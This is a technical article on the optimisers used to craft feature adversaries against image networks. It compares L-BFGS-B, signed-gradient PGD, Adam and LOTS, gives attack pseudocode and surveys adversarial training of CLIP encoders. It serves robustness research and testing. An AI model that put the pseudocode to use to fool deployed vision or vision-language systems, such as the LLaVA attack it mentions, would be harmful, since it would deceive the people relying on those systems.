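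Plain gradient descent with a fixed step of 0.01 also gets the first pixel right in one iteration. But each iteration removes only 1% of the second pixel's error, so cutting that error a hundredfold takes 459 iterations and as many gradient evaluations. A larger step helps only a little. At 0.02, the first pixel jumps back and forth between 0 and 1 indefinitely, and the best fixed step, about 0.0198, still needs 231 iterations to cut both errors a hundredfold.

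A problem with only two pixels is unusually easy for L-BFGS. Nocedal proved that, with exact line searches, L-BFGS minimises any quadratic whose curvature is positive in every direction, but it can take as many iterations as there are variables. If Caffenet were a linear map from the image to FC7, the objective would curve in at most 4,096 directions, one for each feature, and the limit would be 4,096 iterations. Real networks aren't linear, so this guarantee doesn't apply. Liu and Nocedal's convergence proof covers only uniformly convex functions, which curve upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount. The rectifiers in a network also make the gradient jump whenever a unit switches on or off. L-BFGS estimates curvature from recorded pairs of steps and gradient changes, and a pair recorded across such a jump can give a poor estimate.

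On general test problems, L-BFGS usually needs far fewer iterations than this limit. In all of Liu and Nocedal's very large tests, it converged in far fewer iterations than there were variables. They also tested the conjugate gradient method, which stores only a few vectors and does less arithmetic per iteration. Its running time was competitive when the function was quick to evaluate, but L-BFGS was much better on a problem where evaluation was slow. Zou, Navon and colleagues (1993), in *Numerical Experience with Limited-Memory Quasi-Newton and Truncated Newton Methods*, found that L-BFGS performed best overall among the limited-memory quasi-Newton methods they tried, on problems that included oceanography and meteorology. *Large-Scale Unconstrained Optimization* says that limited-memory methods need few computing resources but do not converge rapidly, though it is comparing them with methods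 that use fuller curvature information. None of these studies tested an image search through a network, but their results give no reason to think that L-BFGS makes little progress per iteration.

### Keeping every pixel within its limits

L-BFGS on its own has no limits on the variables. Byrd, Lu and Nocedal, in *A Limited-Memory Algorithm for Bound-Constrained Optimization*, added them in 1995 to produce L-BFGS-B. For a feature adversary, delta and the scale from 0 to 255 set the limits for each pixel. Each iteration has five steps:

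1. Build a quadratic model of the loss from the current gradient and the stored pairs.
2. Move along the negative gradient. When a pixel reaches its limit, stop that pixel and continue with the others, until the model's value stops falling.
3. Hold the stopped pixels at their limits and minimise the model over the free ones. If this takes a free pixel outside its limits, shorten the move.
4. Search along the line from the current image to the resulting point. Start with the full step and shorten it until the loss falls by enough.
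5. Compute the new gradient and store the new pair, unless yᵀs is too small or negative.

The path in the second step bends at every limit it meets. In the two-pixel problem with delta at 0.4, the initial direction is (50, 0.8), so the first pixel reaches 0.4 at a path length of 0.008, when the second has moved only to 0.0064. The second pixel then continues alone and reaches its limit at a path length of 0.5. If the model starts with a curvature of 1 in every direction, its value falls along the whole path, so the path ends at (0.4, 0.4), the best point inside the limits. L-BFGS-B reaches it in one iteration.

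On a real image, the algorithm must sort the path lengths at which the pixels reach their limits and examine the segments between them in order. Byrd and colleagues showed how to update the model from one segment to the next without going through every pixel again. The work per segment depends on the square of the number of stored pairs, and they call the total work negligible when fewer than about ten pairs are stored. But the algorithm must still examine the segments one after another. This suits a central processor (CPU) better than a graphics processor (GPU), which gets its speed from doing many calculations at once.

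### The search over a penalty constant

Label attacks with L-BFGS had an extra cost that comes from the problem, not the optimiser. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that produces a chosen wrong label by minimising

c |r| + loss(x + r, chosen label), with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

L-BFGS-B keeps pixel values within the valid range. The constant c multiplies the size of the change, so the search barely alters the image and leaves the label the same if c is too large, but alters the image more than necessary if c is too small. The smallest change should therefore come from the largest c that still produces the target label, although Szegedy and colleagues describe their search as finding the minimum c that works. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) avoids this confusion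 by describing the aim as finding the constant that gives the adversarial example at minimum distance.

*Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) describes the search for the constant as bisection, which repeatedly halves the range of possible values. Each halving takes another complete optimisation run.

Huawei's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.lbfgs* (2019) can take up to 4,500 iterations per image. It multiplies the label loss, rather than the size of the change, by a constant, and doubles this constant until the network gives the chosen label. It tries up to 30 values of the constant, with up to 150 iterations for each. Every run starts from the original image, so the code doesn't reuse the progress made with the previous constant.

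Sabour and colleagues avoided this multiplication by fixing delta, which let them pass the limits directly to L-BFGS-B and run it once per source-guide pair. In the experiment for which they report a maximum, each run had at most 500 iterations, a ninth of the worst case in Huawei's code. Complaints about how much computation L-BFGS label attacks need therefore don't fully apply to feature adversaries.

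Label attacks were still practical on a small scale. Szegedy and colleagues trained a network on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits and a pool of adversarial examples, part of which they continually replaced. Its test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of the same size regularised only by keeping the weights small.

### Memory and arithmetic

Memory is not the obstacle for L-BFGS on Caffenet. Comments in the 2011 version of L-BFGS-B, as copied into the molecular simulation program CP2K, give its working storage as 2mn + 11m² + 5n + 8m numbers for n variables and m stored pairs. With ten pairs and Caffenet's input size, this is 3.9 million numbers, or about 31 MB at 8 bytes each. Five pairs, the typical number according to the NEOS Guide's *Quasi-Newton Methods*, would need even less. Liu and Nocedal found that storing more than a few pairs brought only marginal gains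 on very large problems.

The arithmetic is more substantial. The table applies the published operation counts to Caffenet, with ten stored pairs. The last row is an estimate. Based on the sizes of Caffenet's layers, a forward pass takes about 700 million multiplications, and a gradient evaluation takes about as much computation as two forward passes, as estimated earlier.

| Part of one iteration | Multiplications |
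|---|---|
| L-BFGS: search direction from the two loops | 6.3 million |
| L-BFGS-B: following the bent path, including the sort | 6.1 million, plus the work for each segment |
| L-BFGS-B: minimising over the free pixels, if all are free | 40.8 million |
| One gradient evaluation at FC7 | about 1,400 million |

The two loops of plain L-BFGS take less than half a percent of the arithmetic in a gradient evaluation. The NEOS Guide counts about twice as many operations as Nocedal, but this would not change the conclusion. Handling the pixel limits raises the optimiser's share to about 3%. Most of this comes from one matrix product. Its arithmetic grows with the square of the number of stored pairs, so storing five pairs instead of ten would cut it by about three quarters. Byrd and colleagues describe how to reuse much of this product when few pixels reach or leave their limits between iterations,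 but the code they tested did not do this.

Even 3% of the arithmetic can take significant time if a slower processor does it. On a CPU that manages a billion of these multiplications per second, the 47 million in an L-BFGS-B iteration would take 47 milliseconds. A GPU can run a network of Caffenet's size forward and backward in much less time, so the optimiser could take longer than the network despite doing far less arithmetic. The 47 milliseconds is an estimate, and it is too high if many pixels are at their limits.

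### Trial steps, batches and transfers

The line search adds relatively little computation, because quasi-Newton methods usually accept the first trial step once they have stored a few curvature pairs. The average should be closer to one gradient evaluation per iteration than two, so 500 iterations would take between 500 and 1,000 evaluations per image pair. Zhang and Günther's face maps take 500 each with a much simpler update, so L-BFGS would need at most about twice as many.

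The difficulty of batching probably matters more. A GPU can evaluate many images together much faster than one by one, but L-BFGS needs a separate history, scale and step length for each image, and images finish after different numbers of iterations. Huawei's code runs the L-BFGS-B routine from the Python library SciPy on one image at a time, so most of the GPU's capacity may be idle.

Joining the images into one long vector does not solve the batching problem, because although the total loss is still the sum of the separate losses, the optimiser would calculate one scale and one step length for all the images, and the slowest image could hold back the rest. A version of L-BFGS could instead keep a separate history for each image and send all the trial images through the network together. For a hundred images, storing ten history pairs each would take about 1.2 GB, which fits on a modern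 GPU. Poor batching is therefore mainly a limitation of the usual software. Methods that apply the same simple update to every image, such as signed steps or Adam, avoid it.

Moving data between the CPU and the GPU may also have slowed the optimisation. SciPy's routine runs on the CPU, so each evaluation requires sending the image to the GPU and bringing the gradient back. At 4 bytes per number, each transfer for Caffenet is about 0.6 MB, which would take about 0.06 milliseconds over a 10 GB per second connection. This is very little next to the other estimates. Idle time probably adds more delay than the transfers, since each processor must wait for the other to finish before starting its next task.

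Huawei's code also has two avoidable problems. It runs the network once to obtain the loss, then calls a separate function for the gradient, which runs the network forward again. By the earlier estimate, this takes the equivalent of three forward passes instead of two. More seriously, the loss passed to SciPy includes the size of the change and multiplies the label loss by the constant, but the gradient is that of the label loss alone. A line search compares the actual fall in the loss with the fall predicted from the gradient, so this mismatch can cause it to reject useful steps or stop early. Timings of this code would therefore include the effects of these problems as well as the time L-BFGS itself needs.

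### Long runs and the scale of the original experiments

A run can also waste time by continuing after the match has stopped improving usefully. Nocedal's tests in 1980 mostly continued until the gradient's length fell below 10⁻⁸. Liu and Nocedal asked for less accuracy because practical applications usually don't need that much. A feature adversary may need even less, since a tester can stop as soon as the distance ratio is low enough for the purpose. Sabour and colleagues don't say how many of their runs reached the maximum of 500 iterations or how the ratio fell along the way. Much of their computation may have gone into small final improvements, or the runs may have needed all of it.

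The experiments at FC7 used more than 20,000 pairs, formed by pairing each of 20 source images with every guide in a set. If every run had used 500 iterations, they would have taken more than 10 million gradient evaluations. At an assumed 10 milliseconds each, one pair would take 5 seconds and 20,000 pairs about 28 hours on one machine. That is manageable for a single experiment but slow to repeat for several layers, bounds and networks.

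Sabour and colleagues used only 2,000 pairs for layers with more features, such as Pool5, "for computational expedience". The arithmetic of L-BFGS itself depends on the number of pixels, not the number of features, and a gradient evaluation at Pool5 should take slightly less computation because it leaves out the fully connected layers. The reason for the smaller set may instead have been the search for each adversary's nearest neighbours, which compared its features with those of many other images. Each comparison at Pool5 involves 9,216 numbers instead of 4,096.

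They report no running times, and no measured time for L-BFGS on the feature-matching objective has turned up elsewhere. The closest is a comparison of label attacks by Ozbulak and colleagues, but it compares the attacks' loss functions by number of iterations, not the optimisers by running time. They also mention that critics consider Carlini and Wagner's label attack substantially slower than L-BFGS. The evidence that L-BFGS is slow for feature matching therefore consists of operation counts, the structure of published code and the judgement of later authors. Based on the operation counts, the most likely causes are the number of gradient evaluations and the lack of batching, but only timed runs could show how much each contributes.

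## Replacing L-BFGS with signed gradient steps or Adam

The cheapest possible search computes one gradient, at the source, and moves every pixel once by the full bound:

x = s − δ · sign( ∇ ‖φₖ(s) − φₖ(g)‖² )

The sign function turns each component of the gradient into +1, −1 or 0, so a pixel moves by δ whether its gradient is large or tiny. The step takes one gradient evaluation, while a full-length L-BFGS-B run takes 500 or more. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* had introduced the same step for label adversaries under the name "fast gradient sign method".

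### What one gradient can do

Sabour and colleagues tried the single step at FC7 and checked whether the resulting features resembled those of the guide's neighbours. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to the features of images near the guide in feature space, centred it on the guide, and computed how probable the altered image's features were under it. The one-step images fitted this distribution less well than the images from L-BFGS-B. The paper reports these results only as plots, without a distance ratio, so they don't show how far from the guide the one-step images end up.

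In the two-pixel problem, one step reduces the loss only from 12.82 to 12.52, a distance ratio of 0.99. Both gradients are negative, so both pixels go to the bound at (1, 1), although the first should have stopped halfway. The features become (10, 1) instead of (5, 0.8).

The same step would produce a very good label adversary. Suppose the network assigns the guide's label whenever the two features add up to more than 5.5. The source's features add up to 0, the guide's to 5.8, and the altered image's to 11. A label attack like this only has to raise one number, and raising it too far does no harm, so on a roughly linear network it should move every pixel to its limit. Feature matching at FC7 has to bring 4,096 numbers to particular values, and overshooting a value is as bad as falling short of it.

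The two-pixel network is linear, so the signed step alone causes the failure there. Real networks add a second difficulty, which Sabour and colleagues isolated by replacing the network with its linear approximation around the source:

φₖ(x) ≈ φₖ(s) + J (x − s)

A linearised search replaced the network with a linear approximation around the source image, using the Jacobian J, which holds the derivative of every feature with respect to every pixel. It minimised the distance from this approximation to the guide's features under the usual bound. It could move each pixel by any amount within the bound, so it avoided the crudeness of the signed step, but the images still got no closer than 80% of the original distance to the guide. Searches on the real network reduced the distance to 50% or less at layers as early as Conv2, if the bound was loose enough. Loosening the bound does not reliably help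 the linearised search, because the approximation gets worse further from the source.

Rectifiers probably explain part of this. If a rectified unit is zero for the source image, its derivative with respect to every pixel is normally zero too, so the linear approximation keeps it at zero however the image changes. At FC7, the source and the feature adversary shared only 12% of their active units, so the search must switch on many units that start at zero. The first gradient mostly reflects how to switch off the source's features and contains almost no information about how to switch on the guide's. The search can get that information only by computing new gradients after other changes have pushed some of the guide's units above zero.

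### Repeating the step

The remedy is to take smaller signed steps and recompute the gradient after each one. This is PGD applied to the feature distance:

```
target = features(guide, layer k)
x = source                      # or source plus random noise within the bound
repeat N times:
    loss = sum of (features(x, layer k) - target)^2
    g = gradient of loss with respect to x
    x = x - step * sign(g)
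    x = clip(x, source - delta, source + delta)
    x = clip(x, 0, 255)
return x
```

The loop takes N gradient evaluations, plus one forward pass for the guide. It needs no line search or history, so it also avoids the batching problem of L-BFGS.

The open-source CleverHans library provides this loop as a class named FastFeatureAdversaries, documented in *attacks module*. Its developers describe the class as a "fast implementation" of the method that originally used L-BFGS. It takes 10 steps by default, compared with the 500 iterations that Sabour and colleagues allowed. The documentation gives no distance ratios or timings, so the claim of speed rests on the number of steps, not on a measured speedup at equal quality. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, explain feature adversaries in terms of L-BFGS and then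 refer the reader to FastFeatureAdversaries, so someone who read only the report could think the class uses L-BFGS.

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, another open-source library, offers a PGD variant and one that accepts any PyTorch optimiser. Its example notebook, *Feature Adversaries Attack in PyTorch*, trains a small network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and then matches a batch of up to 32 image pairs at a layer with 100 features. The settings below are converted to levels out of 255, assuming inputs run from 0 to 1.

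| Implementation | Update | Bound | Step size | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans, defaults | signed | 76.5 | 12.75 | 10 |
| Toolbox notebook, PGD variant | signed | 35 | 1 | 100 |
| Toolbox notebook, optimiser variant | Adam | 61 | 2.55 (learning rate) | 100 |

All three bounds are far above the 10 levels that Sabour and colleagues used for photographs, though small images may need larger bounds. On MNIST and on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, they succeeded with some images but had to loosen the bound for others until traces of the guide became visible. The notebook reports how often the network still gives the source's label and how large the changes are, but not the feature distance, so its output cannot show whether the representations match. The two variants also cannot be ranked from this output, because they run with different bounds.

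### Choosing the step size

Larger steps let a pixel reach its limit sooner but leave fewer values it can end on. With a bound of 10 levels and steps of 1, a pixel needs 10 steps to reach its limit and 20 to cross from one limit to the other. If a tester lowers the bound in CleverHans to 10 levels but leaves the step at its default of 12.75, the first step moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient to its limit. A step in the opposite direction then moves a pixel from +10 to −2.75, or from −10 to +2.75. After the first step, these pixels can take only four values, −10, −2.75, 2.75 and 10, however many steps follow.

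In the two-pixel problem, signed steps of 0.1 work well. Both pixels rise together, and after five steps the image is (0.5, 0.5), with a loss of 0.045. The first pixel's gradient is then zero, so only the second pixel keeps rising, and after eight steps the image is (0.5, 0.8) and the loss is zero. Gradient descent with the best fixed step needed 231 iterations to cut both errors a hundredfold, because it moved the second pixel in proportion to a very small gradient. The sign function removes this imbalance in step size without estimating curvature.

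The first pixel stops, however, only because it lands on exactly 0.5. If a rounding error left it at 0.5000001, its gradient would be 0.00001. The sign function would turn this into a full step down to 0.4, where the pixel adds 0.5 to the loss. The next step would take it back up, and the cycle would repeat. Double-precision arithmetic gives exactly 0.5 after five additions of 0.1, but it gives 0.7999999999999999 after eight. On a real computer, therefore, the second pixel jumps instead, between about 0.8 and 0.9. This adds only 0.005 to the loss because the second feature is much less sensitive.

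On a photograph, few pixels need a change that is exactly a whole number of steps, so most would oscillate even in exact arithmetic. With a step of size a, the first pixel's feature can stay wrong by up to 10a, which adds up to 50a² to the loss. This maximum is 0.5 for steps of 0.1 and 0.005 for steps of 0.01, but with steps of 0.01 the second pixel needs 80 steps to reach 0.8. A sensible compromise is to start with large steps and halve them whenever the loss stops falling. It also helps to keep the best image found so far, since many pixels in the last image may be at the worse end of their oscillation.

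A step of one level also keeps every image along the way a valid 8-bit image, provided the source is an ordinary 8-bit image and the bound is a whole number of levels. Adam and fractional steps produce values in between, which must be rounded before the file is saved. When rounding spoils a label adversary, the repair described in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* changes one pixel at a time until the attack works again. For feature matching, each trial change would take another forward pass.

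### Random starts and momentum

A random start adds noise within the bound to the source before the first gradient evaluation. Different starting points can lead to different end points, so a tester can run the search several times and keep the closest match, though each restart takes the full number of gradient evaluations. The noise may also activate some units that are zero for the source, so gradients can flow through them from the first step. CleverHans uses random starts by default in its ordinary 40-step PGD attack on labels but lists no such option for FastFeatureAdversaries.

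Momentum addresses gradients that change direction from step to step. The optimiser keeps a running total v and uses its sign instead of the sign of the latest gradient:

v = μ v + g
x = x − step · sign(v)

The decay factor μ controls how quickly old gradients lose influence. If a pixel's gradient keeps changing sign, its contributions partly cancel, whereas a small but steady gradient builds up. Papernot and colleagues note that attacks using signed steps with momentum won the targeted and non-targeted attack competitions at NIPS 2017. Those attacks aimed to change the predicted label, and overshooting does little harm to that goal.

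Momentum can do a lot of harm in feature matching. At CleverHans's default decay factor of 1, old gradients never fade. In the two-pixel problem with steps of 0.1, the first pixel reaches 0.5 after five steps with a running gradient total of −150. The gradients beyond 0.5 are positive, but cancelling that total takes five more steps, so the pixel continues to the bound at 1. With a decay factor of 0.9, it still reaches 0.9. A tester who adds momentum to a feature search should therefore lower the decay factor or shrink the steps as the match improves.

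### Adam

Adam keeps two running averages for each pixel, one of the gradient and one of its square:

m = β₁ m + (1 − β₁) g
v = β₂ v + (1 − β₂) g²
x = x − lr · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The hats mark a correction for starting the averages at zero, lr is the learning rate, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The usual values of β₁ and β₂ are 0.9 and 0.999. On the first step, m̂ equals g and √v̂ equals the absolute value of g, so Adam begins with a signed step that moves every pixel up or down by lr.

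Adam and signed steps differ in later iterations. If a pixel's gradient keeps its sign and size, the ratio m̂/√v̂ stays near 1 and the pixel keeps moving at full speed. If the gradient alternates around zero, m̂ shrinks while √v̂ does not, and the pixel slows down. A plain signed step cannot reduce the step separately for each pixel in this way. Adam also ignores constant differences in scale. In the two-pixel problem, the first pixel's gradient is large partly because its curvature is 100 instead of 1, but that factor appears in both m̂ and √v̂ and cancels.

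Adam does not necessarily reach a match sooner. With a learning rate of 0.1, it brings the two-pixel image to about (0.47, 0.49) after five steps, with a loss of 0.087, almost twice that of the signed steps. The average in m̂ then carries the first pixel past its target to about 0.70 after ten steps, and the loss rises to 2.1. The oscillations die out, but a smaller learning rate would have avoided most of them. Adam and signed steps each take one gradient evaluation, so Adam saves computation only when it needs fewer steps.

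Adam also has no built-in way to respect the pixel bound. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* compares three remedies. One is to clip the image after each step, as PGD does, but clipping changes the image without changing the running averages, which can disturb an optimiser with momentum. Another is to clip inside the loss function. A pixel that goes far past its limit then has a gradient of zero, and the search cannot tell that it should come back. The third remedy optimises a new variable w in place of the pixel. For feature matching with lower and upper limits l and u, it would be

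x = l + (u − l) · (tanh(w) + 1) / 2

which stays between l and u for any w. On MNIST label attacks with their best loss function, Carlini and Wagner, who wrote the paper, found average distortions of 3.41 with clipping after each step, 4.11 with clipping inside the loss and 3.47 with the new variable. Clipping after each step therefore did no visible harm there.

The toolbox instead replaces the hard limit with a penalty. Its notebook sets `lambda_`, presumably the penalty's weight, to 1.0 without explanation. Because a penalty doesn't strictly enforce the limit, a tester should check the largest pixel change afterwards.

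Adam's reputation for this kind of work comes largely from the same comparison. Carlini and Wagner tried standard gradient descent, gradient descent with momentum, and Adam. All three gave solutions of identical quality, but Adam converged much more quickly. Their 2016 experiments attacked labels rather than features, penalised the size of the change, and did not test signed steps. When they compared loss functions, they ran Adam for 10,000 iterations at each of 20 values of the penalty constant, or 200,000 gradient evaluations per image, although it usually came within 5% of the optimum in the first 1,000 iterations. Most of the computation came from the search over the constant and the generous iteration limit, so changing the optimiser alone would not have removed it.

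### Training encoders on cheap feature attacks

Training networks on adversarial examples, known as adversarial training, was practical with L-BFGS only on a small scale, but a few signed steps per image make it affordable. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, used them to retrain CLIP's image encoder so that small pixel changes would no longer move its features far. Their method, FARE, minimises this quantity over the encoder's weights, averaged over the training images:

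max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖² over z, subject to ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ δ

Here φ₀ is the fixed original encoder and φ is the copy being trained. The inner search uses no guide image. It pushes the features away from those of the clean image, as the disruptive attacks of Ganeshan and colleagues do, so its results are not strictly feature adversaries. The code uses nearly the same loop, but the reference is the clean image's features and the update has a plus sign.

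A random start can also be necessary with this loss. At the beginning of training, φ and φ₀ are identical, so at z = x the feature distance and its gradient are both zero, and a signed step leaves z unchanged. Any noise that changes the features gives the search a direction to follow.

Schlarmann and colleagues took 10 steps of one level per image and trained for two epochs on ImageNet. They estimated that this took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP originally, which is consistent with a rough count. Two epochs cover about 2.6 million images, and each image requires ten gradient evaluations for the attack and one for the weight update, for a total of about 28 million. CLIP's original training processed 12.8 billion images. With 500 L-BFGS iterations per image, the perturbations alone would have needed 1.28 billion evaluations, or about a tenth of the original training.

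Their main comparison was with TeCoA, an earlier method that needs class names because it trains on adversarial examples computed from labels. The table gives average accuracy for their larger CLIP model on 13 datasets that neither method trained on. The attacks ran 100 iterations for each of two loss functions.

| Encoder | Training bound | Clean images | Attack at 2/255 | Attack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
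| Original CLIP | none | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE | 2/255 | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE | 4/255 | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

FARE keeps about 7 percentage points more clean accuracy than TeCoA at either training bound. Its robustness is similar to TeCoA's in most columns but clearly worse when trained at 2/255 and attacked at 4/255. TeCoA is ahead on ImageNet, as expected, because it trains on ImageNet's labels. The feature loss also keeps the new encoder's features close to the old ones, so Schlarmann and colleagues could put the encoder into LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, without retraining the rest.

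Schlarmann and colleagues did not test whether 10 attack steps were necessary. Earlier work had found 2 or 3 enough for training runs of 300 epochs, but they reasoned that a short run might need stronger attacks to compensate. One of their side experiments is consistent with this. The original TeCoA model was trained with 2 attack steps for 10 epochs. Their version used 10 steps for 2 epochs, the same total of 20 attack steps per image, and raised accuracy under attack on ImageNet from 35.8% to 53.2% at a bound of 1/255. Accuracy under attack on the other datasets stayed at 38.2%. Other training settings may have differed, so the step count may not account for the whole gain.

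A step count that is enough for training can be far too low for testing. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA with the original encoder output a chosen sentence, using perturbations bounded by 2/255. The attack succeeded in 59.3% of cases with 500 iterations and in every case with 10,000. A tester who stopped at 500 would have wrongly concluded that an undefended model was considerably robust. The attack never succeeded against the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, even with 10,000 iterations.

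FARE becomes unstable when the training bound is large. Khodabandeh, Afzali and colleagues (2025), in *LORE*, found that clean accuracy dropped sharply early in training, especially at 8/255 and 10/255. Their version adds a limit on how far the features of clean images may drift:

‖φ(x) − φ₀(x)‖² ≤ ρ ‖φ₀(x)‖²

A small extra network sets the weight of this limit for each image during training. On a smaller CLIP model trained at 4/255, average clean accuracy on 13 other datasets rose from FARE's 44.7% to 50.2%, and accuracy under attack at 4/255 rose from 18.2% to 22.5%. The gains were only 0.5 and 1.2 points at a training bound of 1/255, which suggests that the limit matters mainly when perturbations are strong.

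Later methods differ in what the inner search attacks. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) and *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) again use text as the reference. The latter reports that examples computed from cosine similarity may fail to fool CLIP once richer descriptions replace the original text, so training on them leaves gaps in robustness. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains one encoder on FARE's feature loss and another on labels, then combines their weights. Each encoder needs its own PGD examples, which roughly doubles the attack steps per image. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) applies a loss like FARE's to CLIP's text encoder.

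The number of steps has also fallen again. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) describes training with 2 steps per image, with both the bound and the step size at 1/255. Unless the search begins with random noise, the first step takes a pixel to its limit, and the second can only leave it there or return it to its original value. Training with this attack still gave an average accuracy of 35.61% under attacks at 1/255, and 38.39% with extra penalties on features and class scores. FARE had the best clean accuracy in that comparison.

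The robustness a feature loss provides depends heavily on the training images. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) reports that a FARE encoder trained at 4/255 on Tiny ImageNet, which is much smaller than ImageNet, classified only 0.62% of flower photographs correctly under a 10-step attack at 4/255. Khodabandeh and colleagues measured 6.4% on flowers for a FARE encoder trained on full ImageNet, although their attacks ran 100 iterations per loss function. The stronger attack left more accuracy intact, so the gap must come from the encoders or the test images.

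*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) reports that adversarially fine-tuned encoders respond much less than the original CLIP to random noise on clean images from 16 datasets. A feature adversary for such an encoder will probably have a higher distance ratio at the same bound, and a step count chosen on the original CLIP may not be enough.

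## LOTS: steps scaled by the largest gradient component

A signed step uses the direction in which each pixel should move but does not account for how strongly the loss depends on that pixel. Layerwise origin-target synthesis (LOTS) does, by dividing the whole gradient by its largest component, so the most sensitive pixel moves by a full step and the others move proportionally less. Rozsa and colleagues proposed it in 2016 as a way to match features without L-BFGS.

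### The earlier hot/cold attack

LOTS extends hot/cold, a label attack that Rozsa, Rudd and Boult introduced in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*. Hot/cold uses the class scores that a network computes just before its final probabilities. It constructs a vector ω with one entry per class. The entry for the wanted ("hot") class is the absolute value of its current score, the entry for the present ("cold") class is the negative of its score, and all other entries are zero. If an image scores 8 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for car, the vector for turning the cat into a dog is (−8, 3, 0).

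The attack needs only one backward pass, to turn this vector into a direction in pixel space, Jᵀω, where J is the Jacobian of the class scores. It moves the image in this fixed direction in growing steps until the label changes, then uses a binary search to find the smallest change that works. It can target only classes the network was trained on.

LOTS replaces ω with the difference between the target features t and the current ones:

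Jᵀ (t − φₖ(x)) = −∇ ½ ‖φₖ(x) − t‖²

The right-hand side is the negative gradient of the feature-matching loss. The loss can now use any layer and any target vector, including the features of a guide. LOTS can also compute a single gradient and search along its direction, but Rozsa and colleagues recommend computing a new gradient after each step because this makes the changes to the image harder to see.

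### Raw gradients and the PASS score

The hot/cold paper also introduced the perceptual adversarial similarity score, PASS, to measure how similar an altered image looks to the original. PASS first aligns the two images with a homography, a transformation that can shift, rotate or tilt a picture as a change of viewpoint would. It then computes the structural similarity index, SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and structure in a small window around each pixel:

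SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)/(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁) · (2σₓσᵧ + C₂)/(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂) · (σₓᵧ + C₃)/(σₓσᵧ + C₃)

Here μ is the mean brightness in the window, σ is the standard deviation, and σₓᵧ is the covariance between the two images. The small constants C prevent division by zero. PASS averages the result over all windows, and a score of 1 means perfect similarity.

Raw gradients produced better images than signed ones, as measured by PASS. On a handwritten 9, the signed gradient changed pixels by at most 13 levels to produce a wrong label, and the image scored 0.727. The raw gradient changed pixels by up to 22 levels but scored 0.979, because it left most of the background unchanged. For a photograph of a goldfish on a 152-layer ResNet, the signed gradient's largest change was 4 levels and its score was 0.917, compared with 17 levels and 0.983 for the raw gradient. A tester who limits the largest pixel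 change, as Sabour and colleagues did, would prefer the signed-gradient images.

PASS also has limits. Rozsa and colleagues based it on earlier research into SSIM and did not report ratings by human viewers. They found that a good threshold varies with the dataset. In the LOTS experiments they computed PASS on greyscale copies of the images, so it would miss a change of colour that left the brightness the same.

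### The algorithm

The full search, with pixel values from 0 to 255, is short:

```
t = target features at layer k
x = source                 # working copy, not rounded
x_out = source             # rounded copy, returned at the end
while x_out fails the stopping test:
    g = gradient of 0.5 * sum of (features(x, layer k) - t)^2
    peak = largest absolute value in g
    x = clip(x - g / peak, 0, 255)
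    x_out = round(x)
return x_out
```

The published listing adds the scaled gradient instead of subtracting it. With the loss as defined, that would move the features away from the target, so anyone copying the listing should check the sign. Zhang and Günther subtract it in their later version.

If the gradient at three pixels is 40, 10 and −2, the pixels change by −1, −0.25 and +0.05. The algorithm keeps the unrounded copy so that these fractions add up. If the proportions stay the same, the second pixel's change appears in the rounded image after three steps and the third pixel's after eleven. If the algorithm instead rounded the working image after every step, a pixel with less than half the peak gradient would return to its old value each time.

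The search ends when the distance to the target falls below a threshold, for a system that compares features, or when the network gives the target label, for a classifier. Testing the rounded copy ensures that the saved file passes. But the gradient comes from the unrounded copy, so the test needs its own forward pass. If a gradient evaluation takes about as much computation as two forward passes, the test increases the computation per step by about half. Testing only every few steps would avoid most of this.

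LOTS sets no bound on the perturbation. Each step changes a pixel by at most one level, so only the number of steps limits the total change. By contrast, *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes feature matching on faces with Sabour and colleagues' objective, which limits how far each pixel can change.

### LOTS and signed steps on two pixels

For a step whose largest pixel change is a, the gradient predicts a fall in the loss of

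a · Σ |gᵢ| for a signed step, and a · Σ gᵢ² / max |gᵢ| for a LOTS step

For a given largest change to any pixel, the predicted fall from the LOTS step is never larger than that from the signed step. For a given Euclidean length, the raw gradient direction, which LOTS follows, gives the largest predicted fall. At the start of the two-pixel problem, where the gradient is (−50, −0.8), a signed step of 0.1 has a predicted fall of 5.08 and a length of 0.141. The LOTS step with the same largest change has a predicted fall of 5.00 and a length of 0.100.

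The first LOTS step moves the image from (0, 0) to (0.1, 0.0016). The first pixel's gradient then shrinks as it nears its target, so the second pixel moves further with each step. After five steps, though, the image is only at (0.5, 0.018), with a loss of about 0.31 and a perturbation length of 0.50. Five signed steps reach (0.5, 0.5), with a loss of 0.045 and a length of 0.71.

From the sixth step on, the first pixel's gradient is zero, so the second pixel has the largest component and moves by the full 0.1. After 13 steps the image is at (0.5, 0.818) and the loss is about 0.0002. The search with signed steps takes eight, and the final perturbations are almost the same length. LOTS therefore makes a smaller change only if the search can stop early. If a tester accepted a distance ratio of 0.16, both searches would stop after five steps, and LOTS would have changed the image less.

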